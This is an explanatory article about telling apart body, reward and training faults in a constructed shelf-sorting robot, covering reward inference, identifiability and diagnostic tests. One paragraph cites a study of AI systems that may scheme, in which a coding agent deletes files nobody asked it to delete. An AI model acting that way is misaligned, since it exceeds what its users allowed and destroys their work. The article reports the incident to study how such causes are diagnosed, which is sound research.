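A robot can have a poor body, a poor reward and poor training at once, and it helps to know how much each one hurts performance. The following way of splitting the performance loss among them is invented, like the shelf robot, and isn't a standard measure in robotics.

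The original robot has a 0.7 m arm and gets a point for a box on any shelf. Suppose that with perfect training it would never drop a box at the low shelf, but would drop 1 in 1,000 at any higher shelf it can reach. That tiny difference breaks the tie between sorting the boxes and putting them all on the low shelf. Rounded to whole boxes, the figures are:

| Case | Boxes on the correct shelf |
| --- | --- |
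| The designers' target | 100 |
| Best policy for this body | 70 |
| Best policy under the designed reward | 35 |
| The trained robot | 30 |

The robot falls 70 boxes short. The body accounts for 100 − 70 = 30 of them, the reward for 70 − 35 = 35 and learning for 35 − 30 = 5. Those last five are the low-shelf boxes that the robot dropped.

A longer arm alone would gain nothing, even though the body accounts for 30 boxes of the shortfall, because these figures do not measure the gain from each repair. With a 1.2 m arm, the best policy for the body gets all 100 boxes right, but the best policy under the old reward still puts everything on the low shelf and gets 35. If training still loses five, the new robot gets 30, as before. All 30 boxes of the body's share of the shortfall have moved to the reward's share, which has risen from 35 to 65.

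| Arm | Reward | Best for the body | Best under the reward | Trained robot, if learning loses 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 m | Any shelf | 70 | 35 | 30 |
| 1.2 m | Any shelf | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| 0.7 m | Correct shelf | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| 1.2 m | Correct shelf | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Correcting the reward gains 35 boxes with the old arm, and the longer arm then adds another 30. The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the robot learns the top shelf as easily as the others. If the robot never learns to place a box there, it loses those 30 boxes as well as the usual five and gets 65. The short-armed robot with the corrected reward also gets 65, so the longer arm adds nothing in this case.

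### When less training gives a better robot

The body's share can't be negative, because no policy beats the target of 100. The reward's share can't be negative either, because no policy beats the best one for the body. The learning share can be negative, because a robot that has not fully learned a bad reward may do better than one that has fully learned it.

Suppose the team starts the short-armed robot with a policy copied from a person who sorts boxes properly. At first it gets 45 boxes right and drops many of the rest. Training on the old reward then steadies its grip, and the count rises to 55. With further training, the robot puts more boxes on the low shelf, and the count falls to 35. If the team stops training at 55, the learning share is 35 − 55 = −20. The three shares still add up to the shortfall, since 30 + 35 − 20 = 45.

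Karwowski and colleagues measured such drops by subtracting the true score at full optimisation from the best true score reached along the way, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The constructed robot's drop of 20 boxes out of a possible 70 would be about 0.29. The researchers also devised a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the drop. Stopping early isn't a general remedy, because about four in five of their experiments showed no drop, and more training usually does no harm when there is no drop. A team also can't tell when to stop unless it has some information about how far its reward departs from what it wants.

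When the learning share is negative, a good repair can look like a bad one. A better training program may lower the number of correct boxes from 55 to 35 because it trains the robot to follow the faulty reward more closely. The team might then mistakenly go back to the old program or suspect a worn gripper.

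## Why watching the robot is not enough

A team could avoid such mistakes if a robot's behaviour showed both what the robot was aiming for and how good it was at achieving it. But behaviour depends on aim and ability together, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. Suppose an observer watches the constructed robot put every box on the low shelf, day after day. At least four descriptions fit:

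| What the robot aims for | How well it pursues that aim |
| --- | --- |
| A box on any shelf | Well, since the low shelf is the easiest |
| Each box on the shelf named on its label | Badly, since it has learned to use only the low shelf |
| As few boxes as possible on the low shelf | As badly as possible, since it always picks the worst action |
| Nothing | It repeats a fixed movement |

The robot's "aim" here is the reward its policy acts as if it were maximising. The team can look up the designed reward, but the robot's aim may differ from it, as the CoinRun character's did when it ran past the coin.

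### Any aim can fit any behaviour

Nothing in the robot's behaviour rules out the third row of the table, even though it looks absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, including mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

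For any reward and any policy, some planner would turn that reward into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. It also assumes that the observer knows the dynamics, which for a robot include the length of its arm. Measuring the arm therefore removes one unknown but doesn't help the observer separate the robot's aim from its competence.

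Preferring the simplest explanation of a robot's behavior does not rule out empty explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a reward and a planner, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behavior must contain enough information to generate the robot's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's. Two empty explanations are hardly longer than the policy, which puts them among the simplest available. One combines no aim with a planner that always follows the policy, and the other uses a reward that gives a point for doing exactly what the policy does.

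Simplicity also fails to separate an aim from its opposite. If a robot picks the best action for a reward R, it also picks the worst action for −R. Turning one description into the other takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program. (All this holds for programming languages that can express such steps briefly. Someone could invent a language that makes a favourite explanation artificially short.)

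Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people find reasonable are more complicated than the empty ones, because they have to specify the size of every human bias. This part of their argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation may be no longer than its rivals, which also have to reproduce a complicated policy. But even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be only a few symbols longer.

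### What people add to what they see

People judge each other's aims and abilities all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. For example, when a waiter drops a tray, hardly anyone supposes that the waiter wanted to break the glasses.

Mikulik (2019, *2-D Robustness*), in a forum discussion of AI systems, proposed describing how a system copes with new situations by two quantities, capability and alignment, instead of one. This separates a system that breaks down from one that competently pursues the wrong objective, which Mikulik considers generally more dangerous. Mikulik concedes that there is no obvious way to measure either quantity.

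One commenter on *2-D Robustness* asked why anyone should use two quantities if behaviour doesn't split into them. Another replied that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out only the naive method, which uses behaviour alone. People have other information, can often tell incompetence from a wrong aim, and can run experiments such as giving the system a little more training. The second commenter had earlier described a robot that searches for a good movement and fails on a new task because the search is too hard, although its reward is correct. An engineer who knows how the search program gets stuck can explain this failure better that way than by saying the robot perfectly pursues some strange reward that favours the failed movement, though the behaviour fits both explanations.

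I find no conflict between the theorem and this reply, because the theorem leaves out what the engineer knows about the search program.

 

Another commenter suggested measuring ability by inferring a reward from the system's behaviour, training a new system on that reward, and counting the steps the new system needs to do equally well. The theorem applies to the first step, inferring the reward. If the inference treats the behaviour as optimal, the inferred reward will favour a clumsy robot's clumsy movements, and the robot will count as an expert.

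Infants and dogs can tell some cases of unwillingness from cases of inability. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Unwilling versus unable*, had an adult fail to hand toys to infants, either by teasing them or by accidentally dropping the toy. Infants aged nine months and older were more impatient when the adult teased them, but six-month-olds were not. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, ran a similar test on 96 pet dogs. An experimenter brought food to a hole in a clear panel, then teasingly pulled it away, dropped it, or found the hole blocked. The dogs never got the food in these trials, but they were more impatient when teased. The dogs may have understood the experimenter's intentions, or they may only have learned which movements tend to lead to food.

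In both studies, the observers saw how the attempt failed as well as the result, whereas someone who finds an empty shelf sees only the result. Familiar cues may also mislead people watching a robot, since an arm that pulls back from a shelf might be avoiding a joint limit. According to *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, 2015), children go beyond watching and can design informative experiments to find hidden constraints on what someone can do.

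The cause is even harder to identify from reports of an incident alone. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI systems may have pursued goals of their own, discusses a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent might have an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The study gives an incident a lower score when an ordinary error is at least as plausible as a conflicting objective. The researchers expect error to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviours as models improve. That expectation relies on knowledge of the models' abilities from outside the reports.

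A robot may also fail because its internal map is wrong. The shelf robot might aim for the correct shelf and move well, but have the middle shelf mapped at 1.9 m. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites proofs that differences between an agent's internal model and its real surroundings strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

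### What an unreachable shelf hides

Even an observer who knew exactly how the robot turns rewards into behaviour couldn't learn from watching it what the reward is for an outcome it can't reach. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what such an observer would still not know about the reward, even with unlimited data.

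They call a step from one situation to another *unreachable* if no possible run from the starting point includes it. One of their theorems concerns a robot that takes every available action sometimes, and better actions more often. Its runs determine its reward except for three kinds of change, which leave the runs the same. The first is adding potential-based bonuses of the kind Ng and colleagues described. The second is shifting reward between the possible results of one action without changing the average. The third is any change to the rewards on unreachable steps.

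Suppose the constructed robot can place a box on the low shelf for 1 point, reach for the top shelf, or do nothing. Its 0.7 m arm can't get the box onto the top shelf, so reaching earns 0 points, as does doing nothing. If the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to e²ʳ, where r is the action's expected reward, it uses the low shelf about 79% of the time and chooses each of the other actions about 11% of the time. Those figures stay the same whether a box on the top shelf would earn 1,000 points, earn nothing, or lose 1,000 points. The reaches come from the randomness in the robot's choices, but an observer might well conclude from them that it values the top shelf.

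The ambiguity is total only if the robot can never land a throw. If it can land 1 throw in 100, throwing is worthwhile once the top-shelf bonus exceeds 100 points, so if a well-trained robot never throws, we can infer that the bonus is at most 100. With a success rate of one in a million, we can infer only that the bonus is at most a million. The middle shelf is more informative because the robot can reach it. If the observer knows that the robot has learned to stock that shelf reliably, leaving it empty is good evidence that the reward doesn't favour stocking it.

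A team that has the designed reward in a file can simply read what it gives for the top shelf. The theorem matters when someone has to infer a reward from behaviour, and especially when they plan to use it with a different body. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's results change, a reward inferred from the old behaviour may assign that action any average value in the new conditions. For example, a command that always dropped the box with the short arm might place it on the top shelf with a longer one. The old data say nothing about whether that is good. (This result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as the shelf robot's do.)

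Asking people to compare complete runs leaves the same gap, because no run from the usual start ends with a box on the top shelf. Comparing short clips can narrow the gap if some clips begin with a box that a person has already put on that shelf.

### Mistaking inability for dislike

An observer who doesn't know about a limit can make the reverse error of treating an unavailable option as a rejected one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this error in robots that learn from people's choices. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

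To measure the harm, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person crossing four 20-by-20 grids that contained lava and a goal square. The person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and a robot used it to infer how much the person cared about lava and time. The robot either knew the person's true set of options or assumed a wrong one. The loss is how much worse the robot then did, by the person's true reward, because of the wrong assumption. Each average covers 24 cases:

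| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's mistake | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Missed some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The last kind of error caused by far the most harm on average, although a few extreme cases account for much of that average. The median loss was zero in every row, and the largest single loss was 24.7. The damage is greatest when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers, because the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. This usually doesn't happen when the robot only adds options, because the person's real alternatives stay on its list and at least one of them is usually worse than the choice.

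The same thing can happen to a person who is too short to use a high shelf. Suppose someone can reach only 1.9 m, and their kitchen has a shelf at 2.0 m. Keeping their baking tins on that shelf would be worth 2 points to them, while a cupboard is worth 1 and the counter 0. They can't reach the shelf, so they use the cupboard. A household robot starts out undecided about whether the shelf is worth 2 points to them or 0. It assumes that people choose by the e²ʳ rule and that this person could have used the shelf.

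On those assumptions, the person would choose the cupboard about 12% of the time if they liked the top shelf and 79% of the time if they didn't. Seeing them choose the cupboard once therefore makes the wrong idea, that they don't like the top shelf, 6.7 times as likely as the truth. Five independent choices make it about 13,600 times as likely, so more watching makes the robot more certain of its mistake. If the robot took the person's height into account, it would expect them to choose the cupboard 88% of the time under either idea, and it would correctly remain undecided.

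This case matches the fourth row of the table, because the robot has added an option that would have been the best. If its list also omitted the counter, the cupboard would be the worst option on the list, as in the last row. Either way, a robot tall enough to use the shelf would keep the tins off it and so fail to give the help this person most needs.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the most harmful kind of error less likely. That is reasonable advice on average, but it wouldn't help here, because the robot's only mistake is assuming one option too many.

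### If it tries, is the aim right?

Watching whether a robot attempts a task is not enough to tell whether its reward or its hardware is at fault. A robot that keeps stretching towards the top shelf seems to have the right goal and too short an arm, while one that never lifts a box seems to lack the goal of lifting it.

But a robot with a correct reward may stop attempting a task that it physically can't do. Suppose the short-armed robot earns a point for each box it puts on the shelf named on the box's label and loses 0.01 points for each lift, to save energy. Early in training, it sometimes lifts boxes towards the top shelf but can't reach it. Each delivery includes 30 boxes for that shelf, and lifting them all loses 0.3 points and earns nothing, so training gradually removes those lifts. The trained robot leaves the boxes on the floor. An observer who saw only the trained robot would probably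 blame the reward, even though the reward was correct throughout.

A robot with a bad reward may also look as if it is trying to do its task. A bonus for height can teach it to wave boxes in front of the top shelf. OpenAI's simulated hand learned to hover in front of an object because that looked like grasping.

Robots that learn from demonstrations can repeat the movements they learned even when there is nothing to achieve. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the robot still picked up the dressing and moved to put it in the basket.

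*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found related errors across six such models. The arm could still go to an object's training position after the researchers moved the object, or repeat its earlier reach after they asked for a different object. In one of the models, π0.5, the internal attention linked to the object's name shifted to the object's new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. With everything in its usual place, the same reach would have looked like a deliberate attempt to fetch the right object.

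## Tests that tell the causes apart

An engineer can't find out why a shelf stays empty just by watching the robot's usual routine. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late. The missed grasp alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the engineer needs evidence from each component involved.

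Six tests can provide such evidence for the shelf robot. Scoring records and calculating reach take a few hours at a desk, so it makes sense to do those first. The other tests need time on the robot or in a simulator. The engineer should test each shelf separately, because the middle and top shelves may be empty for different reasons.

### Score the wanted and the observed behaviour

The engineer writes a record of what the robot should have done, takes a record of what it did, and scores both with the designed reward. If the robot was capable of the intended behaviour but the unwanted behaviour scores at least as high, the reward is at fault. It is best to use the same scoring program as in training, because the mistake may be in the code, as it was with Popov and colleagues' brick-flipping arm.

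For the shelf robot, the engineer can start with one box labelled for the middle shelf. The robot gets 1 point for putting it on either the middle or the low shelf, so the reward doesn't favor the correct shelf.

Whole deliveries are easier to misread. The robot's actual delivery scored five points less than the 100 for a perfect delivery only because it dropped five boxes, so the gap doesn't show that the reward favours sorting. Putting all 100 boxes on the low shelf without dropping any would also score 100. A perfect delivery is also impossible with the 0.7 m arm. The best this robot could do is sort 70 boxes and leave 30 aside, which would score only 70. The two records being compared should therefore assume the same rate of dropped boxes, and the record of the wanted behaviour should be something the robot can do.

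If the wanted behaviour scores higher than what the robot does, the fault is probably in the training or the body. One team trained simulated humanoids to hold poses, using a reward from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The humanoids often reached the pose and then fell over. The reward gave points at every time step and typically dropped when a humanoid fell, so staying upright would have scored higher, and the team blamed poor optimisation. Starting with short training attempts and gradually lengthening them made the humanoids fall less, which supports that explanation.

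Two records test only one comparison. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea to many. A person ranks a set of runs from best to worst, the reward ranks the same runs by their scores, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the rankings agree:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 when the rankings fully agree and −1 when they completely disagree.

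In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so this driver scores higher than a parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. The reward-based and human rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

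The same calculation works for four possible deliveries by the shelf robot:

| Delivery | Boxes on the correct shelf | Points under the designed reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts 70 boxes and leaves 30 aside | 70 | 70 |
| Puts all 100 on the low shelf | 35 | 100 |
| Puts 95 on the low shelf and drops five | 30 | 95 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the designers rank deliveries by the number of boxes on the correct shelf, they prefer the sorted delivery to both low-shelf ones, but the reward ranks it below both. The two rankings agree on the other four pairs, so the coefficient is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. If the reward gave one point for each box on the correct shelf and nothing else, the coefficient would be 1.

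A poor choice of runs can hide the fault. If every run fills only the low shelf and the runs differ only in how many boxes the robot drops, the designers will prefer the runs with fewer drops, the reward will score those runs higher, and the coefficient will be 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend runs that differ visibly in behaviour, such as runs from partly trained agents with different rewards. The runs in each pair should also start under the same conditions, because otherwise a harmless potential-based bonus can reverse their order.

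The number of runs matters too. In Muslimani and colleagues' small grid world, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game, the coefficient reliably predicted a reward's success only with a large enough set of preferences. The main experiments collected only 10 preferences per round, for at most four rounds.

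People seem to choose better rewards when they can see the coefficient. When Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of rewards, the practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the practitioners had not. Both groups could see how their reward scored each pair of runs, so the benefit presumably came from having a single summary number. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

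Researchers test learned rewards in a similar way. *Position* (2026) compares reward models' rankings of real robot runs with people's rankings, using only pairs where people preferred one run. *FLORA* (2026) points out that public benchmarks score whole runs or track progress, and don't test whether a model can find the moments when a robot acts poorly. Its own benchmark has human labels for 4,861 time steps in 40 runs by two-armed robots. For the shelf robot, a model would need to find the moment when the gripper starts carrying a middle-shelf box towards the low shelf.

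### Calculate the reach and search for a path

The robot can't reach the top shelf, which a tape measure shows is 30 cm above the gripper's highest point. The middle shelf is within the robot's reach and load limits if the robot stands close and bends its elbow.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the arm can get to the shelf. In *Agentic Robotics*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that a step can be valid in a symbolic plan and still have no feasible motion. For example, if a sprinkler pipe runs in front of the top shelf, a 1.2 m arm may not fit past the pipe even though it is long enough to reach the shelf.

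The engineer can use a *motion planner*, a program that searches for a path from the arm's starting pose to its goal pose. The planner treats each pose as a point in *configuration space*, which has one dimension for each joint. The poses in which the arm would hit the pipe or the rack form the obstacle region, which the path must avoid. The planner usually searches by sampling poses at random and connecting them where it can.

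If the planner finds a path, the arm fits, but a path may still exist when it finds none, because the random poses may have missed a narrow gap. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) explain in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* that a planner of this kind would need infinitely many samples to guarantee that no path exists.

An *infeasibility proof* can rule out every path in finite time. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define it as a closed surface that lies entirely in the obstacle region and separates the start from the goal. Any path between them has to cross the surface, where the arm would hit something. The surface consists of all poses q for which some function M(q) equals zero, and M has opposite signs at the start and the goal.

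Li and Dantam's program tries to build this surface while an ordinary planner searches for a path. It sorts the planner's sampled poses into those connected to the start (or the goal) and the rest, then trains a classifier whose boundary between the two groups is the candidate surface. It divides this surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions. If it finds collision-free points, it gives them to the planner, which may use them to extend its paths, and then trains a new surface. Given enough time, the program either finds a path or proves that none exists.

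These proofs take a lot of computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of joints. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) reports that earlier versions of the method handled four joints and then five. Using a graphics processor, Li and Dantam's program averaged 8 and 22 seconds on two five-joint problems and just under a minute on two six-joint ones, one of which required an arm to reach inside a shelf.

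Rath and colleagues trace the boundaries of the obstacles directly, so their program can identify which obstacles block the way, which for the robot in this example would be the pipe. The program took 3 to 7 seconds with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds with five, and ran out of memory with six. The result also depends on how finely the program traces the boundaries. In one demonstration, a coarse setting made it report that no path existed when there was one.

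Both methods account only for the shapes of the robot and the obstacles. The arm might fit past the pipe but be too weak to carry a box there, or the robot might be able to push an obstacle aside that the program treats as fixed. Both methods also require the goal to be a valid pose, so they can't help with the 0.7 m arm and the 2.0 m shelf, where we already know from measuring the arm that no pose reaches the goal. Some planning systems use learned classifiers to guess quickly whether a motion is feasible, which can speed up a search but doesn't prove that the motion is possible or impossible.

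People can also easily mistake ruling out one way of doing a task for ruling out the task itself. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with hidden difficulties, includes a box slightly wider than the gripper can open. The task is only to get the box into a marked square. A calculation correctly shows that the robot can't grasp the box from the sides, but the robot can push it into the square.

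### Let a person or a script drive

If the calculations don't rule the task out, someone can try it with the same body but without the trained policy, either by driving the robot by remote control or by writing a script of commands. If either method gets a box onto the middle shelf, the task is possible, and the cause must be the reward or the training.

An operator's failures are much weaker evidence, because the operator may be clumsy or hampered by a delay in the controls. The best policy could do at least as well as the operator, and possibly better. For the top shelf, the tape measurement is the evidence of a mechanical limit, and 50 failures by an operator would add little to it.

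A single success shows only that the task is possible. If the store needs 95% of boxes to land safely, the operator would have to succeed 59 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that this rate is achievable. That takes about an hour at one minute per box, whereas retraining takes weeks.

The operator must have the same limits as the policy. An operator standing beside the rack can read labels that the robot's camera can't see, so a success would show that the arm is good enough but not that the camera is. To test both, the operator should work only from the robot's own images. Nobody should guide the arm by hand, because they might supply torque that the motor can't.

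A script can also use information that the robot lacks. Xie and colleagues ran two scripts on every version of every task in their benchmark. One was written to account for the hidden difficulty and completed the task, which proved that the simulated body could do it. The other used the standard approach without this information and failed. The same method would help with the shelf robot. If a script succeeds with a bent elbow and fails with a straight arm, the engineer learns that the robot can do the shelf task and which movement to look for in the trained policy.

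### Change the reward, then the arm

The engineer can also retrain the robot with one part changed at a time. If the engineer keeps the 0.7 m arm but rewards only boxes on the correct shelf, the constructed robot fills the middle shelf but not the top one. This suggests the old reward was why the middle shelf had been empty. If the engineer instead restores the old reward and lengthens the arm to 1.2 m in simulation, both shelves stay empty because the old reward still doesn't encourage the robot to use them.

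The robot fills the top shelf only when the engineer changes both the reward and the arm, so these two experiments, which change one at a time, wrongly suggest that neither matters. A team that suspects more than one fault should therefore train all four combinations of old and new reward with short and long arm. It should also repeat each combination several times with different random seeds, because training involves chance.

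When a robot improves after its reward is changed, the old reward may have ranked the behaviours wrongly, or it may have ranked them correctly but given points too rarely for the robot to learn, as with Popov and colleagues' stacking-only reward. Scoring the wanted and observed behaviours under the old reward shows which explanation is right.

The long arm needs its own trained policy. Domae and colleagues point out that the same commanded displacement doesn't necessarily produce the same physical behaviour on a different robot. If the engineer reuses the old policy, the robot may fail because the policy's commands don't suit the longer arm.

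The engineer also has to decide whether the simulated arm gets heavier as it gets longer. At 0.4 m from the shelf, holding a 2 kg box with a 3 kg arm takes about 14 N·m. If the arm's weight grows in proportion to its length, the 1.2 m arm weighs about 5.1 kg and holding the box takes about 18 N·m, which leaves the 20 N·m motor little torque for moving it. Keeping the weight fixed is better for diagnosis because it isolates the effect of reach, but success with the fixed-weight arm doesn't show that a real 1.2 m arm would work. The simulated motors also have to be realistic, since the researchers who trained Spot to run found that their simulator had misjudged what the real motors could do.

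### Lower the shelf in steps

An engineer can test whether reach is the obstacle by lowering the top shelf from 2.0 m. With its shoulder 0.4 m back from the rack, the short-armed robot can reach a height of 1.57 m. If reach is the only obstacle, success should jump from zero to nearly its usual rate when the shelf is just below that height. If the robot hasn't learned to place boxes high up, success is more likely to rise gradually as the shelf is lowered. If the reward doesn't favor using the shelf, lowering it may make no difference.

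These constructed results show the three patterns:

| Shelf height | Short arm, driven by a good script | 1.2 m arm, correct reward, poorly trained policy | Original robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.8 m | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1.6 m | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 1.5 m | 95% | 45% | 0% |
| 1.4 m | 95% | 60% | 0% |

The original robot's column shows that the result depends on what drives the robot. Its arm is too short for the 2.0 m shelf, but its policy ignores the shelf at every height, so there is no jump. A policy trained on the correct reward might also show no jump if it had learned to ignore the top shelf during training. Using a script or an operator avoids this problem. Retraining at each height does too, but takes much longer.

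A jump can have other causes, such as training that included only shelves up to 1.55 m. To check, the engineer can move the robot back so that its shoulder is 0.5 m from the rack. Its maximum reach then falls by 8 cm, to 1.0 + √(0.7² − 0.5²) = 1.49 m. If the jump also moves down by 8 cm, the arm is almost certainly the cause, because a gap in the training data would be unlikely to produce the same shift.

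The rule for counting successes can also create a jump. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that scores by how much a simulated robot meets each requirement (a positive score) or misses it (a negative score). In a task to put a pudding in a basket, one policy's attempt counted as a success by 0.056 mm and another's as a failure by 14.9 mm, although the two results looked much the same. In a task with two mugs, all five of one policy's failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, and both mugs were resting on their plates each time.

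In the shelf test, the engineer can avoid this problem by measuring how far below the shelf the gripper stops. If a script raises the short arm as far as it will go, the gap should be 43 cm at a shelf height of 2.0 m, 23 cm at 1.8 m and 3 cm at 1.6 m. The engineer could identify the limit from this linear pattern before the robot had placed any boxes.

Waiting before counting a success also helps, because a box may touch the shelf while it is still in the gripper. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let one policy continue for a second after each of its 47 successes on the two-mug task. The goal stayed satisfied for the whole second in only 16 cases.

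### Compare commands with movements

An engineer can use the logs to find out whether the robot tried to reach a shelf and what stopped it. The engineer compares each joint's commanded position with its measured position, and checks whether any motor was at its limit for torque, speed or temperature.

| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| No command ever sends the gripper towards the shelf | The policy isn't attempting the task, because of its reward or its training |
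| The arm stops short with a motor at its limit | This movement needs more than the motor can give |
| The arm stops short with its motors well within their limits | Something is in the way, or the controller is following commands too weakly |
| The arm follows every command, but the box misses the shelf | The policy is aiming at the wrong place, or the position readings are wrong |

The original shelf robot's log matches the top row for both empty shelves. It contains no sign of the short arm, because the robot never tries to extend the arm fully. A clean log therefore doesn't rule out a mechanical limit on a movement the robot doesn't attempt.

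An overloaded motor also doesn't prove by itself that the task is beyond the robot's mechanical limits. If the robot reaches for the middle shelf from too far away with a straight arm, the log correctly shows an overloaded shoulder motor, even though the robot would have succeeded by moving closer and bending its elbow. The engineer still has to check whether another movement would avoid the overload.

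A signed score is useful here too. One of Mensah and Kress-Gazit's examples subtracts the size of a wrist motor's torque command from a limit of 12 N·m. For the shelf robot's shoulder, the same rule with a limit of 20 N·m gives a margin of about 6 N·m with the bent elbow and −3 N·m with the straight arm. Their tool works only in simulation, where it can read the exact state of the robot and its surroundings. On a real robot, sensors report at different times and with different delays, so a small gap between command and movement may come from timing alone.

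A log can contain evidence of a failure's cause that nobody notices, as happened in one of Xie and colleagues' tasks. A robot had to put blue cubes in a box that had a nearly invisible lid. The AI model controlling the arm commanded the gripper to descend to 0.045 m, but it stopped at 0.0614 m. The model inferred that the cube had caught the front wall of the box, so it shifted the cube sideways and tried again. The gripper stopped at the same height. Stopping at the same height in two places suggests a flat surface such as the lid, but the model concluded that the cube was resting on the floor of the box and released it.

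Some faults don't appear in the log. In another of the tasks, the simulator adds a fixed error to the commanded wrist angle but leaves it out of the reported angle. The command and the reading therefore agree even though the wrist is in the wrong position. An engineer would need a camera or a protractor to find this kind of error.

### The LEAF benchmark

Xie and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether AI models can diagnose failures like these. They distinguish slips from traps. A robot can usually fix a slip, such as a missed grasp, by trying again. In a trap, the usual approach is wrong and repeating it won't help. The benchmark has 40 tasks for a simulated arm, each with at least one trap. In one task, a card is too thin to pick up from a flat board, so the robot has to slide it to the edge first. In others, a key turns only one way, or a bar has a hidden weight at one end. Each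 task comes in three versions, for a total of 120.

The models receive camera images and the arm's reported position, and they control the arm by sending target positions. They get up to three attempts at each version and receive a success or failure result only after each attempt ends. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, in 47.5%. Within three attempts, they reached 86.7% and 82.5%, respectively.

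The models' first attempts succeeded 75% to 100% of the time when the problem was a constant error in position or a blocked grasp. Both models succeeded only 20% of the time when the problem was a misleading shape or a transparent obstacle, and 33% of the time when it was a hidden physical property such as weight or friction.

To find out whether the models failed because they misunderstood the problem or because they couldn't carry out the solution, Xie and colleagues returned to failed first attempts on eight of the geometry and physics tasks. They gave fresh copies of each model the record of the failure, along with different amounts of information, and allowed one retry. These are the success rates over two rounds:

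| What the model learned about the failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the attempt had failed | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Also the measured error | 50% | 53% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 86% | 83% | 58% |

All three models did much better when told the cause of the failure, even though the body, task and model stayed the same. The main obstacle for the two leading models was therefore diagnosis. Sonnet 5.5, a weaker model, still failed in 39% of retries when it knew the cause, partly because it handled objects less reliably. It held on to an object at the first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. Hu and colleagues report a similar weakness in an early evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which did worst on simulated tasks that needed precise or dynamic motion.

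The table is based on few cases. Astra had 14 failed cases, Opus 15 and Sonnet 18, and each case was retried twice at every level of information. Opus's rise from 43% to 93% is an increase from 13 to 28 successes out of 30, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its drop to 83% after learning the repair is only three fewer successes. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models followed the repair too rigidly, but such a small difference may be due to chance.

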